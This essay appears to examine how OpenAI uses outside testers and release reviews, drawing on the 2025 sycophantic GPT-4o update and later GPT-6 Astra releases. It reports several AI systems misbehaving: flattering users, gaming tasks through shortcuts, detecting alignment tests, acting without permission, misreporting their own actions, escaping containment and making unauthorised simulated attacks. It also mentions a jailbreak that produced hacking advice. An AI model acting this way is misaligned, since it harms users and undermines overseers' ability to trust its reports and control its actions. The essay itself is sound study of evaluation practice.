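Outside testers sometimes test the fix as well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a repost of an OpenAI update, describes repeated rounds of attack, repair and retesting, with roughly weekly meetings.

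The process worked less well for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The institute's experts found one attack that produced forbidden hacking advice for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI changed its safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. OpenAI responded that its own outside red teamers had confirmed that this configuration blocked every verified serious attack of this kind. That is some evidence that the fix worked, but the institute's experts had invented the attack and were probably the best people to look for a variation that still worked.

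The last step is to record what the developer did not fix, and why. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model it released for anyone to download and modify. Outside assessors reviewed how the company had estimated the worst that someone could do with a modified version, and they recommended changes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

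### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one case, the sycophantic GPT-4o update, in which it went ahead with a launch despite its testers' doubts. It published two accounts of the update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Willison (2025) had criticised this account as "relatively thin", but he compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good engineering report on a service failure.

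OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It typically tests many small training changes separately, then combines them in one model. This time the changes included the new reward based on thumbs ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model more sycophantic. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

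The combined model did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. The company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of release review. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, so they missed sycophancy, which mainly harms users with no bad intent.

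The A/B test also looked good, because the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But such tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to get better ratings. Its ratings were therefore likely to improve whether or not its answers did, which made the A/B test a much weaker check on this update than on one trained without that reward.

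Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The reviewers had to decide whether these impressions alone were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. They launched it because users had responded well, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

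The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Giving the update to 1% of them over the same weekend would have exposed at most about five million people, though people might have taken longer to notice the pattern.

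### How much weight a tester's unease deserves

OpenAI concluded that it should have listened more closely to its testers. That seems right for this update, but it doesn't show how often such doubts are correct. Neither account includes the number of testers who had doubts, or how often testers had called earlier updates slightly off when nothing was wrong.

Suppose ten testers try every update. Each has a 15% chance of disliking a good update and a 40% chance of disliking a bad one, and one update in ten is bad. If three testers object, the chance that the update is bad rises only from 10% to about 16%. If six object, it rises to about 91%. These numbers are invented, but they show why reviewers should count the objections and compare them with the usual number. The calculation assumes that testers judge each update independently. If one tester persuades five others, their six objections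 may provide little more evidence than one.

Testers' impressions can also reflect their taste. Staff who have used one version for a year may dislike any change in its manner, even one that most users would welcome. But OpenAI's testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and they could react to a fault that nobody had thought to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and adding a thousand users to the A/B test would not have made up for that.

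A vague objection is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. Staff could ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, write a hundred similar prompts in which the user is wrong or wants approval for a bad plan, and compare how the old and new versions respond. This might take a few days, a delay that does little harm when the update is meant to improve a chatbot's personality.

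### Which promises OpenAI kept

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to release review, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned to let interested users try a version before launch "in some cases", through an opt-in alpha phase.

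By late 2026, there was good evidence that a model's behaviour could block its launch. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was meant to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done.

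The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which ones. GPT-6.1 Astra was also less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain said it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its limits.

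In 2025 the scores were good and only the testers' impressions were bad, whereas the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe poor results in internal tests. The decision on Astra therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a model with good scores because experienced testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure in September 2026. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and it had just paused work on its most capable models after another agent got around an internet block.

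Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes wider monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that early testers liked the model's coding and said they needed fewer rounds of revision. These press accounts do not report whether the new model passed the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse.

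OpenAI shows signs of progress on other promises. The GPT-6 Astra card includes a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, a subject that release review did not cover in April 2025. OpenAI also admits in the card that the model's written reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour than its predecessor's. It had promised to disclose limitations of this kind, though mainly for small updates, and GPT-6 Astra was a major launch.

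The opt-in alpha phase is harder to confirm. OpenAI promised it only "in some cases", so it could skip the phase for any launch without breaking its word. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations, which is not the same as inviting ordinary users to volunteer. The early-access scheme for safety researchers doesn't count either, because OpenAI announced it in December 2024, before the sycophantic update.

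### Outside testers in the system cards

A *system card* is a developer's document describing a new model's tests, risks and safeguards. System cards and testers' reports sometimes state how long outsiders had to test a model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these periods with the help of an AI model and checked some by hand, so individual entries may contain mistakes.

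| Model and launch date | Outside tester | Published testing time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "A one-week window" |
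| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio tests their knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. All the periods in the table for 2026 are far shorter than the minimum of 20 working days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. miclchen could include only models with a published period, so the list may not be typical. The only Google model on it dates from 2024, so Google's recent practice is hard to compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

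Short testing periods can leave testers with little to report. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's card but did not state how long Apollo had access. A reader who saw only Apollo's name on a list of testers could assume it had approved the model.

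When outsiders have enough time and access, their findings can change how people read a model's scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes an example in which METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and leaving these out reduced the estimate to about 6 hours.

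Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if a high score might prevent its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these tests its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it had identified the task as an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. These correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

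Outside testers can also reach a less favourable result than the developer. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond the target it had permission to attack, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond it 48% of the time. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through software that other organisations rely on. These attacks were simulated, and the two tests differed, so both results may be correct. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the model's card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

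Customers who try a model early often appear in launch publicity. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra quotes the makers of the coding assistant Devin, who praise the model's computer use, writing and understanding of code. A company has little reason to print customers' complaints there, so readers can learn almost nothing from these quotations about how many faults customers found.

Ahmad and colleagues list details that a developer might disclose about red teaming, including the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list doesn't include the findings that the developer rejected. Outsiders would find those especially useful, along with knowing whether the original tester could check each fix. OpenAI's record for gpt-oss shows that a developer can publish this kind of information without revealing everything about its model.

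### What ordinary users can judge and what needs specialists

Community testers are good judges of whether a chatbot flatters them, misunderstands their dialect, refuses a harmless request or ignores an instruction. They may also notice when an agent does more than they asked. But if the agent gives a false account of its actions, the tester may believe it, and finding the fault then requires records of what the agent did. Such records were probably needed to discover the dishonesty of GPT-6.1 Astra.

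Testing whether a model could help with biological weapons or serious hacking requires specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version that would answer any request, however harmful, and asked them to plan complete scenarios. A developer can't give such a version to thousands of volunteers. The experts scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The novice scores are experts' guesses, since no novices took part.

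The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that some risks involve classified information that developers don't have. It thinks outside assessments should complement internal review rather than replace it. Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging the risk of an answer will require more expertise as models improve, so even specialists' judgements may become less dependable.

Giving outsiders a powerful model is also risky. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that Irregular, a company that tests its models for hacking ability, had accidentally let the models reach the public internet during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Outside testing therefore has to meet the same security standards as the developer's own work, which may exclude small organisations.

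### Who pays testers and what they may publish

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline. The company says payment never depends on the result, which removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient. But an assessor who wants another contract, or early access to the next model, may still hesitate to embarrass OpenAI. Even assessors who decline payment get early access, which Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge can give red teamers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

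Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their reports before publication. Its stated reasons are to protect confidential information and check the facts. METR, Apollo and Irregular have published reports after such a review. OpenAI has also published excerpts from its contracts, so outsiders can see some of the conditions.

Under one excerpt, everything an assessor discovers with a non-public model is confidential, and the definition of non-public models includes individual versions. If an assessor reports a serious fault in an early version and OpenAI launches only a later one, the assessor would apparently still need written permission to describe the fault, because the early version never became public. The same would apply to a model that OpenAI shelves. In another excerpt, confidentiality expires after two years except for trade secrets, but by then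 the model may no longer be in use.

These rules make it hard for outsiders to see when a developer has overruled a warning. OpenAI has told the OECD that outside results help inform its model review (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*), but that doesn't make clear whether a bad result can stop a launch or who decides. The public knows about the doubts over the GPT-4o update only because OpenAI chose to mention them after the update failed. The company would have had much less reason to do so if users had not complained.

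Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without external safety verification. Such an order might have given more weight to the UK institute's unfinished check of GPT-5.5. It would not necessarily have helped the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off, because they worked for OpenAI and had no failed safety test to cite.
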